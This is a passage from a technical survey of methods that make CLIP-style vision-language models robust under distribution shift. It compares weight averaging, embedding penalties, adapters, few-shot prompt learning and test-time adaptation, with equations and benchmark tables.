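L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert r(x)-r_0(x)\rVert^2
$$

Here r₀(x) is the pre-trained embedding of image x, r(x) is the current one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a ViT-B/16, Morelli and colleagues reached 82.8% on ImageNet and averaged 64.5% across ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch. WiSE-FT reached 81.7% and 64.4%.

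The two methods may score alike because they do nearly the same thing. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues solved a simplified case, in which the encoder is a single matrix W and the task loss is a squared error. Their solution for the penalised model can be rearranged as

$$
W_\lambda=W_0+\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\big(W_{\text{tuned}}-W_0\big)
$$

This is the WiSE-FT formula with α = 1/(1 + λ), so a penalty of λ = 1 corresponds to averaging the two models equally. The equivalence is exact only for a linear encoder, but it suggests that some papers have been testing the same idea under different names.

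Penalising changes to the weights is much less effective. In the TRACER comparison, it raised the average on the four variants only from 57.1% to 57.3%. Wortsman and colleagues tried such a penalty at several strengths, and none gave a better combination of accuracy on ImageNet and under distribution shift than the best points on the WiSE-FT path. A weight penalty restricts harmful changes, but it also restricts the many changes that barely affect the embeddings.

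Morelli and colleagues wanted to choose which changes the penalty restricts. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of 16 active features out of 2,048, many of them recognisable concepts. Their method, SAE-FT, penalises any feature that was inactive for an image before fine-tuning and becomes active during it, but lets features that were already active grow or shrink. In one example, pre-trained CLIP classified a pirate ship as a schooner. After fine-tuning, the "schooner" feature was still active, but the "pirate ship" feature had become stronger.

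SAE-FT averaged 64.6% on the four variants, 0.1 points more than the simple penalty, a gain the paper calls marginal. SAE-FT's main advantage is that engineers can inspect what fine-tuning changed. But it needs careful tuning. When the number of active features rose from 16 to 32 with the same penalty strength, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 78.5% to 72.0%.

The fixed reference point in these penalties also limits how well the model learns the new task, which TRACER tries to avoid. It trains the model with a contrastive loss and penalises differences from a second model, the teacher, whose weights are an average of all the weights the first model has had since training began. In an ordinary moving average, the early weights gradually lose influence, so the teacher becomes almost identical to the model it is supposed to restrain. TRACER's average instead counts the weights from the beginning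 and end of training most heavily.

With a ViT-B/16, TRACER reached 82.8% on ImageNet and 65.5% on the four variants. Using a teacher fixed at the pre-trained weights instead lowered accuracy on the variants by about 6 points. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues attribute the improvement to the moving teacher. But Morelli and colleagues' penalty, which also uses a fixed reference, reached 64.5% on the same test sets, so much of the gap may come from how strongly the fixed teacher was applied. The TRACER comparison doesn't include WiSE-FT. With a ResNet-50, TRACER was only 0.03 points ahead of FLYP on the shifted sets and 0.02 ahead of CaRot, a method designed to keep confidence scores reliable.

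(DiVE, from Suzuki and colleagues, and geodesic mixup act on how the embeddings are arranged relative to one another, which raises the separate question of whether that arrangement is worth preserving.)

### Training fewer parameters

Kim and colleagues tested two existing methods that freeze most of a CLIP ViT-B/32 and train only small added modules, called adapters. Both gained 14 points on ImageNet but brought no benefit under shift. They averaged 48.5% and 48.3% on the five shifted sets, compared with 48.7% for the pre-trained model and 44.2% for plain fine-tuning.

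R-Adapter adds a square matrix A after the attention block and after the feed-forward block in every layer of both encoders. Only these matrices change during training. For a ViT-B/16, they contain 20.5 million parameters, about 13% as many as the two encoders. The adapter adds XA to the block's output X. Because this operation is linear, the adapter can be merged into the preceding weight matrix W after training, which returns the model to its original size.

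R-Adapter combines three kinds of averaging:

- During training it switches off each adapter at random 20% of the time, so the model learns to work with many mixtures of old and new layers.
- It keeps a moving average of the adapter weights.
- After training it multiplies the adapters by a coefficient α, set to 0.5 for classification.

The last step is WiSE-FT applied to one layer at a time, because

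$$
W(I+\alpha A)=(1-\alpha)\,W+\alpha\,W(I+A)
$$

where I is the identity matrix. The left side is the layer with a scaled adapter, and the right side is the average of the original layer and the fully adapted one.

Scaling accounts for most of the benefit. Starting from a basic adapter that scored 47.7% on the shifted sets, scaling alone added 5.8 points and random switching alone added 1.9. The complete method, with the new loss, reached 54.3%. It also beat WiSE-FT on larger encoders, scoring 64.8% against 63.0% on ViT-B/16 and 78.9% against 76.9% on the largest CLIP model. Its largest gain on ViT-B/16 was on ImageNet-A (57.5% against 52.2%).

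Both encoders can still compare images with text after fine-tuning with R-Adapter, so Kim and colleagues also tested it on retrieval. They fine-tuned B-sized models on COCO's captioned photographs and tested them on both COCO and Flickr30k, which they hadn't used for training. The table shows Recall@1 in percent.

| Model | COCO, image from text | COCO, text from image | Flickr30k, image from text | Flickr30k, text from image |
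|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained CLIP | 33.1 | 52.5 | 62.1 | 82.2 |
| FLYP | 51.7 | 69.7 | 76.3 | 89.0 |
| FLYP with weight averaging | 52.3 | 70.3 | 77.3 | 91.0 |
| R-Adapter | 53.5 | 71.6 | 78.4 | 91.9 |

Every method improved on both datasets. Flickr30k is only a mild shift from COCO because its captioned photographs are similar, so fine-tuning on COCO helps there even without measures to preserve robustness. R-Adapter's lead of about a point over averaged FLYP may be slightly overstated, because Kim and colleagues used the best value of α for retrieval, 0.8.

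R-Adapter was also tested on open-vocabulary segmentation, in which a model outlines the regions of an image and labels each one using text. A CLIP model adapted with R-Adapter replaced the fine-tuned CLIP inside an existing system, OVSeg. On five datasets not used for training, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose by 0.4 to 2.7 points on four and fell by 0.1 on the other. The original system had fully fine-tuned CLIP and then trained it in a second stage, so R-Adapter did slightly better with a simpler procedure.

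### Flattening the loss

Chopra and colleagues designed GRACE to resist deliberate attacks as well as natural shifts. They derive an upper limit on a model's worst error across ordinary, shifted and attacked images. The limit grows with three quantities, and GRACE has a component for each: the distance from the pre-trained weights, the curvature of the loss around the new weights, and the differences between a class's features in the three kinds of images.

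GRACE limits the distance by freezing the pre-trained weights and training only small low-rank matrices added to them. It reduces curvature by finding, at each training step, a small change to the weights that raises the loss as much as possible, then training the model to do well despite that change. This favors flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect. Curvature varies by more than a factor of ten between CLIP's layers, so GRACE periodically estimates it from squared gradients and allows more complex changes in the most sharply curved layers.

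The third component compares three embeddings of the same image, which come from the clean image, an attacked copy, and the model with altered weights. If G is the 3 × 3 matrix of their inner products, GRACE minimises

$$
L_{\text{GV}}=\sqrt{|\det G|}
$$

which is the volume of the box with the three vectors as its edges. The volume is close to zero when all three nearly coincide. It is also zero when only two of them do, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the embedding is stable.

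The paper compares GRACE with other methods on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. All figures below are for clean images, and the average covers ImageNet-V2, -Sketch and -R. TPGM and SPD are other methods that keep the weights near their pre-trained values.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | V2 (%) | Sketch (%) | R (%) | Average of the three (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 68.4 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 77.6 | 62.6 | 50.1 |
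| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3 | 70.6 | 45.1 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 36.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 73.1 | 51.6 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 47.6 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 73.0 | 49.6 | 71.4 | 64.7 | 48.1 |
| TPGM | 82.9 | 73.5 | 50.2 | 72.8 | 65.5 | 48.5 |
| SPD | 82.4 | 72.8 | 49.8 | 72.1 | 64.9 | 47.9 |
| GRACE | 82.3 | 72.2 | 49.3 | 67.8 | 63.1 | 31.2 |

WiSE-FT has the best average, and the table probably understates its lead. Its scores are close to those Wortsman and colleagues measured at α = 0.7. At their recommended α = 0.5, the average on the same three sets was 68.5%, and the model also beat the pre-trained one on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which no method in this table does.

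GRACE's average is 3.5 points below WiSE-FT's, and on ImageNet-A it scores lower than plain fine-tuning. But it classifies 32.4% of attacked ImageNet images correctly, while the five methods above it score 0%. It is a reasonable choice for someone who expects attacks, but not if unfamiliar images are the only concern.

The paper's measurements suggest that flatness does little to improve robustness to natural shifts. On a ViT-B/32, the sharpest curvature of WiSE-FT's solution was 3.3 on the paper's scale, close to plain fine-tuning's 3.5 and well above GRACE's 1.6. TeCoA, which is designed only to resist attacks, had a curvature of 1.8 but averaged only 37.2% on the three shifted sets. When Chopra and colleagues added GRACE's components one at a time, the embedding penalty raised average accuracy on shifted images and other tasks by 1.5 points, while the curvature component lowered it by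 1.0.

### Does the ranking hold for other encoders?

Morelli and colleagues collected results for three encoders, partly from earlier papers. The table shows average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

| Method | CLIP ViT-B/16 (%) | CLIP ViT-L/14 (%) | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 59.5 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 59.1 | 65.2 | 60.5 |
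| FLYP | 60.6 | 72.8 | – |
| WiSE-FT | 64.4 | 75.8 | 72.8 |
| SAE-FT | 64.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

WiSE-FT stays well ahead of FLYP on the larger CLIP model, and SAE-FT matches WiSE-FT. Newer encoders need protection too, since SigLIP 2 lost 11 points under plain fine-tuning. The small loss for CLIP ViT-B/16 depends on the fine-tuning recipe, because Wortsman and colleagues' plain fine-tuning averaged only 54.9% on the same four sets.

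The results for CLIP ViT-B/32 conflict. Chopra and colleagues found almost no difference between plain fine-tuning (56.0%), WiSE-FT (56.1%) and FLYP (56.3%) on ImageNet-V2, -Sketch and -R. Kim and colleagues' figures for the same encoder and test sets average 53.8% for plain fine-tuning and 61.3% for WiSE-FT.

The choice of α may explain part of this. Chopra and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning moved the weights by a relative distance of 0.38 and WiSE-FT by 0.08. WiSE-FT's distance from the pre-trained weights is proportional to α, so if both figures refer to the same fine-tuned model, α was about 0.2. That would also explain why their WiSE-FT model reached only 70.2% on ImageNet, compared with 76.6% for Kim and colleagues. It doesn't explain why the model scored 5 points below the pre-trained model on ImageNet-R, because ImageNet-R accuracy peaked at about that α in the original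 ViT-B/16 experiments.

The same paper's results on other tasks are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet apparently raised its average accuracy on eight other datasets from 64.9% to 71.5%, but a ViT-B/32's average fell from 59.3% to 57.2%. Accuracy on flower species rose from 67.4% to 75.6% with the ViT-B/16, but Suzuki and colleagues found that it fell to 16.0%. These figures are too inconsistent to rank the methods by.

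Morelli and colleagues tested performance on other tasks using four datasets of mostly everyday objects and animals. The pre-trained ViT-B/16 averaged 86.7%, plain fine-tuning 83.1%, FLYP 85.0% and WiSE-FT 86.5%, while SAE-FT and the simple embedding penalty both reached 87.8%. This is encouraging for the penalties, but these datasets are much closer to ImageNet than datasets of flower species or car models are.

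### Wildlife cameras and satellite images

Pre-trained CLIP does well on ImageNet's variants, so staying close to it is safe there. It does poorly on iWildCam and FMoW, where it has to learn most of the task during fine-tuning. The table shows macro F1 on new cameras for iWildCam and worst-region accuracy for FMoW, both on the shifted test data. The ViT-B/16 results come from Morelli and colleagues, and the larger model's results come from Wortsman and colleagues.

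| Method | iWildCam, ViT-B/16 | FMoW, ViT-B/16 | iWildCam, ViT-L/14 | FMoW, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 11.0 | 18.7 | 15.5 | 23.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 35.6 | 40.2 | 39.9 | 46.0 |
| FLYP | 36.6 | 40.1 | – | – |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 30.8 | 40.3 | 46.1 | 49.5 |
| WiSE-FT, best α | 33.1 | 42.1 | 46.4 | 49.7 |
| Embedding penalty | 34.7 | 42.8 | – | – |
| SAE-FT | 38.1 | 42.8 | – | – |

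Averaging the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights equally raised the larger encoder's score on new cameras by 6 points, even though the pre-trained model was poor at the task. It apparently lowered the smaller encoder's score by 5. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because Morelli and colleagues ran WiSE-FT themselves but took the plain fine-tuning result from another paper. Their best WiSE-FT score was 33.1, at α = 0.8. If their search included α = 1, which means no averaging, their own fine-tuned model scored no higher than that, and averaging didn't hurt it at the best setting. The default α of 0.5 still scored 2.3 points lower than 0.8.

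The ranking from ImageNet doesn't carry over to iWildCam with the smaller encoder, where FLYP beat WiSE-FT. SAE-FT scored highest, but its standard deviation over three runs was 1.6 points, so its lead over FLYP is uncertain. Methods that stay close to the pre-trained model helped more on FMoW, where WiSE-FT with the best α, the embedding penalty and SAE-FT all beat plain fine-tuning by about 2 points or more.

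### Choosing the mixing coefficient without shifted data

An engineer normally has no labelled examples of the shift the model will meet, and accuracy on ordinary validation images is a poor substitute. For the ViT-B/16 in the first table, ImageNet accuracy peaks at α between 0.65 and 0.75, where average accuracy under shift is 2 to 4 points below its best value. Other settings have the same problem. For example, Wortsman and colleagues found that the accuracy from two learning rates could differ by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under shift.

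They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. On the five ImageNet variants, this came within half a point of the best average for both a small and a large CLIP model. But equal averaging can lower accuracy on ImageNet itself. ALIGN, a CLIP-style model from Google, gained 3.4 points on the shifted sets but lost 1.9 on ImageNet, and an image model pre-trained on labelled Google photographs gained 2.3 and lost 2.5.

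Ordinary validation data can at least show when α = 0.5 is too low. On iWildCam, the smaller encoder's ID score was 38.6 at α = 0.5 and 44.8 at α = 0.8. The engineer would see this loss without any images from new cameras. One possible rule is to take the smallest α that loses no more than a point of ID accuracy. On the published ImageNet results, this rule gives α = 0.5 for ViT-B/16 and 0.4 for the largest CLIP model, and both are within half a point of the best shifted average. Two models tuned on the same dataset are weak evidence for a general rule, but this one is easy to try because a new α requires no retraining.

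### What the methods cost

WiSE-FT needs no extra compute for training or inference, and the engineer only has to keep a copy of the original weights. The soup of ViT-B/32 models took about 72 training runs, though it also produces a single model. FLYP trains both encoders, so a ViT-B/16 has 150 million trainable parameters instead of 87 million. Kim and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to train a larger model for retrieval with FLYP. ARF also needs a captioning model and a collection of image-text pairs from the web.

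R-Adapter trains less than a quarter as many parameters as plain fine-tuning and merges its adapters into the original layers afterwards. The embedding penalty requires a frozen copy of the image encoder during training. For a ViT-B/16, this took about 0.6 GB of extra GPU memory but slowed each step by less than 2%. SAE-FT needs a further 70 minutes to store the embeddings and train the autoencoder, about 5% of the total time for ten passes through ImageNet. TRACER takes 38% longer per pass than plain fine-tuning, and CaRot takes 81% longer. GRACE must create attacked images throughout training, and Chopra and colleagues trained it for 50 passes.

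WiSE-FT is the easiest of these methods to try on a model that has already been fine-tuned. It doesn't need the training data or another training run, as long as the original weights are available and fine-tuning started from a head made of text embeddings.

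## How robust is adaptation with a few labelled examples, or with none?

WiSE-FT, FLYP and the other robust fine-tuning methods mostly used all 1.28 million labelled ImageNet training images. Many people who want to adapt CLIP have only a few labelled images per class, or none. Methods for so little data mostly keep CLIP's encoders frozen. They rarely lose as much accuracy on shifted images as plain fine-tuning can, but they also gain little, and better-written prompts often achieve about as much.

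### The 16-image test

The standard protocol takes 16 labelled photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, little more than 1% of the training set. Researchers adapt a CLIP model, usually a ViT-B/16, to these 16,000 images, then measure its accuracy on ImageNet and on four shifted variants that play no part in training: ImageNet-V2, -Sketch, -R and -A. In *Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) compared most of the main methods this way. Following earlier work, they chose settings by accuracy on an ImageNet validation set, which someone with only 16 images per class wouldn't have.

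### Learned prompts and stored examples

CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors that it learns from the labelled images. The prompt for class c becomes

$$
[v_1]\,[v_2]\cdots[v_M]\,[\text{name of class }c]
$$

where all classes share the same M vectors. With four vectors and a ViT-B/16, CoOp trains only 2,048 numbers. The gradient passes back through the text encoder but changes only the new vectors. CoOp's prompts tend to overfit the training classes, so CoCoOp adds a small network that adjusts the vectors to each image. MaPLe learns vectors for both encoders, in several layers, and links the two sets.

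Tip-Adapter learns nothing at all in its basic form. It stores the embedding kⱼ of every labelled image with its label yⱼ, and adds a bonus to the zero-shot score of each class. For a new image with embedding z, the score is

$$
s_c(z)=s_c^{\text{zero-shot}}(z)+\alpha\sum_{j:\,y_j=c}\exp\big(-\beta\,(1-z\cdot k_j)\big)
$$

α sets the weight of the stored images, and β sets how quickly their influence falls as similarity decreases. With β = 5, a stored image with a cosine similarity of 0.9 adds 0.61α to its class, and one with a similarity of 0.6 adds 0.14α. Tip-Adapter-F fine-tunes this store of examples.

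*Training-Only Heterogeneous Image-Patch-Text Graph Supervision for Advancing Few-Shot Learning Adapters* (Mohammad, Behera and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on each test set, shown in the table in percent. The second row repeats Suzuki and colleagues' scores for the same CLIP model, which match the scores the model gets by averaging many prompt templates.

| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A | Average of the four variants |
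|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one template | 66.7 | 60.8 | 46.2 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 57.2 |
| CLIP, many templates | 68.3 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 59.5 |
| CoOp | 71.5 | 64.2 | 48.0 | 75.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| CoCoOp | 71.0 | 64.1 | 48.8 | 76.2 | 50.6 | 59.9 |
| MaPLe | 70.7 | 64.1 | 49.2 | 77.0 | 50.9 | 60.3 |
| TOGA | 72.3 | 65.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 49.8 | 60.8 |

Compared with the single template, CoOp gained 4.8 points on ImageNet and 2.1 on the variants. Among the variants, it gained 3.4 points on ImageNet-V2, which closely imitates ImageNet, but only 1.2 on ImageNet-R. MaPLe gained less than CoOp on ImageNet (4.0 points) but more on the variants (3.1).

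Most papers use the single template as their baseline, which makes the learned prompts look better than they do against many templates. Compared with many templates, CoOp is slightly worse on the variants and 2.5 points worse on ImageNet-R, while MaPLe's lead shrinks to 0.8 points. CuPL, which has a language model write descriptions of each class and needs no labelled images, scored 69.6% on ImageNet and 60.0% on the variants in tests by Wang and colleagues. The 16,000 labelled photographs therefore help on ImageNet, but under shift they add little beyond what better text can provide.

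TOGA, Mohammad and colleagues' own method, trains a Tip-Adapter-style store with the help of a larger network, which it discards after training. It has the best average here, but its 72.3% on ImageNet is below the 73.6% that Wang and colleagues got from Tip-Adapter-F with the same encoder. TOGA also has a large lead in a separate comparison on ImageNet and ten other datasets. That lead is hard to interpret because the zero-shot baseline there scores only 60.3% on ImageNet, which suggests a smaller encoder than TOGA's.

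### Why a frozen encoder limits both the harm and the gain

CoOp changes the text embeddings of the classes but not the embeddings of the images. Suppose it moves a class embedding from t to t′. Since every image embedding z has length 1, the class's score can't change by more than the distance moved:

$$
|z\cdot t'-z\cdot t|\le\lVert t'-t\rVert
$$

This holds for any image, including a sketch unlike anything in the training set. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, because it also changes z. Even with the limit, a small change in score can turn a close decision from right to wrong. Tip-Adapter has a similar safeguard. A drawing far from every stored photograph gets only small bonuses, so the zero-shot scores mostly determine its class.

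The frozen encoder limits the gain for the same reason. If it gives sketches of foxes and sketches of dogs almost the same embeddings, no choice of class vectors can reliably separate them.

More labelled photographs can raise accuracy on ImageNet while lowering it on the variants. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of images per class from 4 to 16, CoOp's ImageNet accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.7%, but its average on the variants fell from 59.7% to 59.2%. Tip-Adapter-F gained 3.0 points on ImageNet and lost 0.3 on the variants. The extra images were all ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the methods probably learned more about such photographs than about the classes in general.

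### Fine-tuning part of the encoder

Few-shot researchers long avoided fine-tuning the encoder because they expected it to overfit. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning it did better than most of the smaller methods. They used a learning rate of one millionth for the encoder, a thousandth of the rate for the classification head, which may be why fine-tuning did so little harm.

| Method (16 images per class) | ImageNet (%) | Average of the four variants (%) |
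|---|---|---|
| Tip-Adapter | 70.3 | 60.2 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 73.6 | 59.6 |
| Linear probing | 73.7 | 60.3 |
| FLYP | 74.3 | 58.2 |
| Fine-tuning the whole image encoder | 72.8 | 61.3 |
| Fine-tuning its top four blocks | 74.3 | 61.2 |
| Top four blocks, with retrieved images | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| Top four blocks, with perturbed features | 74.9 | 61.8 |
| SRAPF (both, in two stages) | 76.4 | 64.4 |

The team recommends training only the top few of the image encoder's 12 blocks. This helped mainly on ImageNet, where accuracy was 75.1% when they trained two blocks and 72.8% when they trained all twelve. The average on the variants stayed between 61.0% and 61.4% however many blocks they trained. The number of blocks mattered much more for FLYP, which also trains the text encoder. Its average on the variants was 61.3% when they trained the top four blocks of each encoder and 58.2% when they trained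 all of them.

To get more training images, Wang and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M for ImageNet's class names. Adding the matching images raised average accuracy on the variants by 2.3 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.8. The gain was 4.3 points on sketches and about 3.5 on renditions, but less than half a point on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. This fits the evidence from pre-training that a model needs to see drawings to recognise them. With the added images, however, the model no longer learns from 16 images per class, and sketches are probably no longer a new style to it. The retrieved images are also noisy, and a search for "lemon" returned a pale yellow umbrella.

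Perturbing the features makes the training task harder. For each training image, the procedure changes the features x in the direction that most increases the classification loss L:

$$
x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)
$$

It repeats this up to ten times with a small step size η, keeps every number within 0.01 of its original value, and trains the model to classify the result correctly. This training added 0.6 points on both ImageNet and the variants. The perturbations mostly pushed features towards the origin, and Wang and colleagues suspect more varied ones would help more.

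Using both techniques at once took 20 hours for ten passes through the data and reached only 73.6% on ImageNet. SRAPF therefore trains first on the retrieved images, then on the 16 images per class with perturbed features, which takes 4.5 hours. Most of its advantage comes from retrieval and the return to clean images, since the second stage reached 75.8% on ImageNet and 64.2% on the variants even without perturbation. With perturbation, SRAPF reached 64.4% on the variants, the same as Morelli and colleagues reported for WiSE-FT, which learned from about 80 times as many labelled ImageNet photographs. WiSE-FT was still about 5 points better on ImageNet.

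### Wildlife cameras and satellite images

Zero-shot CLIP classifies the WILDS datasets poorly, so even a few labels help a lot. In *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization* (2023), Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on fractions of the FMoW and iWildCam training sets as small as 3%, which for iWildCam is roughly 3,900 photographs of 182 species. The table gives macro F1 for iWildCam and accuracy over all regions for FMoW, though many other papers report FMoW accuracy on the worst region.

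| Model and share of training data | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 16.3 | 17.8 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| CLIP, linear probing, 3% | 31.6 | 30.8 | 19.7 | 15.9 |
| CLIP, fine-tuning, 3% | 40.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 18.2 |
| Image-only transformer, fine-tuning, 3% | 28.0 | 24.3 | 16.0 | 9.7 |
| CLIP, fine-tuning, 100% | 60.9 | 55.6 | 42.6 | 25.4 |

Fine-tuning on 3% of the data nearly tripled the score on new cameras. Adding the other 97% raised the score by 17.6 points on familiar cameras but only 7.2 on new ones. CLIP apparently learns the species from the first few thousand photographs, and more about the particular cameras from later ones. Fine-tuning the whole model also beat linear probing on the shifted data, as expected when the pre-trained features suit the task badly.

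The OOD figures are somewhat optimistic, because Vogt-Lowell and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by its OOD performance. They also averaged the weights from the last ten passes of each training run, without including the pre-trained weights as WiSE-FT does. Averaging raised scores by 2.4 points on both OOD tests when models were trained on the full datasets, but it didn't reliably help with little data. With 5% of iWildCam, it lowered the score on new cameras from 21.6 to 19.4.

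### Adapting to a single unlabelled image

Test-time adaptation adjusts the model while it is in use, without labels. The best-known method, TPT, comes from *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2022). Tuning on a labelled dataset can make a model too specific to that dataset, so TPT tunes the prompt on the test image instead.

TPT starts by making 64 views of the image with random crops and other changes. CLIP computes the class probabilities p for each view, and TPT measures their entropy:

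$$
H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c
$$

Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when every class is equally likely. TPT keeps the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, averages their probabilities, and takes one gradient step on the prompt to lower the entropy of that average. It then classifies the original image with the new prompt and resets the prompt for the next image.

The step raises the probability of whichever class already has the highest average probability across the confident views. Suppose a photograph shows a fox in snow, and the only classes are "fox" and "polar bear". A crop of the fox's face gives 70% for "fox", but a crop of bare snow gives 95% for "polar bear". The average for "polar bear" is 62.5%, so TPT makes the wrong answer more likely.

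*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* compares more than 20 test-time methods on a ViT-B/16. The table shows some of its results in percent.

| Method | What it adapts or adds | ImageNet-A | Four variants | Ten other datasets | Synthetic corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 47.9 | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| TPT | The prompt | 52.1 | 59.9 | 65.0 | 25.6 |
| TPS | The class text embeddings | 58.4 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
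| ZERO | A vote among confident views | 56.1 | 60.9 | 64.1 | 23.0 |
| DoTA | Statistics of earlier test images | 58.4 | 62.5 | 65.9 | 25.8 |
| OnZeta | Estimates from earlier test images | 48.6 | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers in the encoder | – | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |

TPT gained 2.7 points on the variants, to 59.9%, but averaging many prompt templates took the same encoder to 59.5%. TPS and DoTA did clearly better. No method did best on everything. DeYO, which recalibrates the layers that rescale activations, gained over 9 points on corrupted images but less than 1 on the variants.

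### The crops do most of the work

Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, changed one stage of this procedure at a time on ImageNet-A. Choosing confident views raised accuracy by 18.94 points, and the method of combining them added 2.13. The gradient step lowered accuracy by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

The 19-point gain, from roughly 40% to 59%, overstates the benefit to a user because CLIP already scores about 48% on the uncropped image. Part of the gain comes from selection undoing the harm from bad crops. The remaining gain of about 11 points is still large, probably because many objects in ImageNet-A are small or off-centre and a good crop enlarges them.

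In the June 2026 benchmark, TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 52.0% after one gradient step to 56.1% after twenty, which took 15 times as long. This is compatible with the result for the gradient step in Sukumar and Thayasiyam's version, because the two methods make their final predictions from different inputs. TPT predicts from the original image, so it can use information from the crops only through the gradient step. Sukumar and Thayasiyam's version predicts from the average of the crops, which already contains that information. ZERO also predicts from the crops, and it reached the same 56.1% without any gradient step.

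Sukumar and Thayasiyam also derived the gradient, which helps explain why one step does so little. With only two classes, let aⱼ be the probability that view j gives to the first class, ā the average over the N selected views, and zⱼ the view's score for that class before it becomes a probability. Their formula then reduces to

$$
\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j}=-\frac{1}{N}\,a_j(1-a_j)\,\ln\frac{\bar a}{1-\bar a}
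$$

The factor aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) is 0.25 for a view whose prediction is split 50–50 and about 0.01 for one predicted with 99% certainty. TPT keeps only the most confident views, which contribute least to the update.

### When confidence picks the wrong crop

Choosing better crops can correct an error only if at least one crop gives the right answer. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that this was true of 49% to 73% of the errors. They then tested how well entropy ranks the crops by measuring how often a randomly chosen correct crop has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one. This happened 79% of the time over all images but only 50% of the time on the fixable errors, which is no better than chance. To avoid selection bias, they used half of each image's crops to identify the fixable errors and the other half to test the ranking.

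On these images, picking confident views gave 20.2% accuracy, compared with 17.2% for random views. Picking views using the correct label gave 84.0%. No real method could do that, but the result shows how much useful information the crops contain. Entropy doesn't capture this information because it measures only how concentrated the probabilities are, so a view that assigns 95% to "polar bear" has the same entropy as one that assigns 95% to "fox".

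Entropy does not account for the size of each crop. Crops range from 8% of the image to all of it, and a tiny crop is more likely to miss the object. Ranking views by crop size as well as entropy raised average accuracy over 15 datasets by 1.0 point, with gains on 14 of them. The result is modest because the method had two settings tuned with labels, while the entropy baseline had none. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested two explanations for the gain and rejected both. The gain largely disappeared when they combined crop size with a better confidence score.

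### How much of the reported progress holds up?

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, reran 15 test-time methods with the same prompt and starting model. With a ResNet-50 encoder, TPT raised average accuracy on the four variants from 40.7% to 43.8%. The best later method, BoostAdapter, reached 44.9%, but it also uses earlier test images. On ten other datasets, none of the later methods that adapt to one image at a time beat TPT's gain of 2.0 points. TPS was level with TPT on the variants in this study, so its 3-point lead in the 2026 benchmark may depend on the encoder or set-up.

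The gains from test-time adaptation shrink further on models that are already more accurate. Sheng and colleagues found that TPT added 0.9 points on the ten datasets to a model with CoOp's learned prompts, less than half of what it added to plain CLIP. On MaPLe, TPT added 0.7 points, and four other single-image methods lowered accuracy. An engineer therefore can't estimate the combined gain by adding the published gains from few-shot learning and test-time adaptation.

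ZERO raised SigLIP's average accuracy on the variants by 5.1 points, but almost all of this came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 45.1% to 61.8%. Accuracy on sketches didn't improve. On the ten other datasets, TPT was the only single-image method to beat plain SigLIP, by 0.2 points. The evidence for test-time adaptation is thus much stronger for photographs in which the object is hard to find than for new styles or new classes. Better prompts may still increase the benefit of adaptation, since extra templates raised ZERO's accuracy on a dataset of textures by 3.1 points and CLIP's by only 0.9.

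TPT also took about six times as long as plain CLIP to process 1,000 images and used 14.7 GB of memory instead of 1.4 GB. It tends to make the model overconfident, and it slightly weakened the model's ability to detect images that belonged to none of the available classes.

### Learning from earlier test images

Some methods keep information from the images they have already classified. This helps most with unfamiliar classes, because many images together can show how the classes differ. OnZeta, one such method, raised average accuracy on the ten other datasets from 63.8% to 69.4%, and on the satellite images of EuroSAT from 42.0% to 58.0%. It did no better than TPT on the four variants.

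The performance of these methods depends on which images arrive and in what order. When Sheng and colleagues mixed in images from unknown classes, OnZeta lost 1.2 points and DPE, a similar method, lost 2.1. The 2026 benchmark also tested streams in which images of the same class tend to arrive together, and most methods scored close to zero-shot CLIP or below it.

Keeping the tuned prompt from one image to the next is much riskier than resetting it. Without resets, TPT's accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%. Early mistakes change the prompt, which then produces more confident mistakes.

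### Choosing settings without validation data

Small methods have few parameters to train, but they still have settings to choose. CLIP-Adapter, for example, uses a small network a to compute a correction to the image embedding x:

$$
f=\frac{x+r\,a(x)}{\lVert x+r\,a(x)\rVert}
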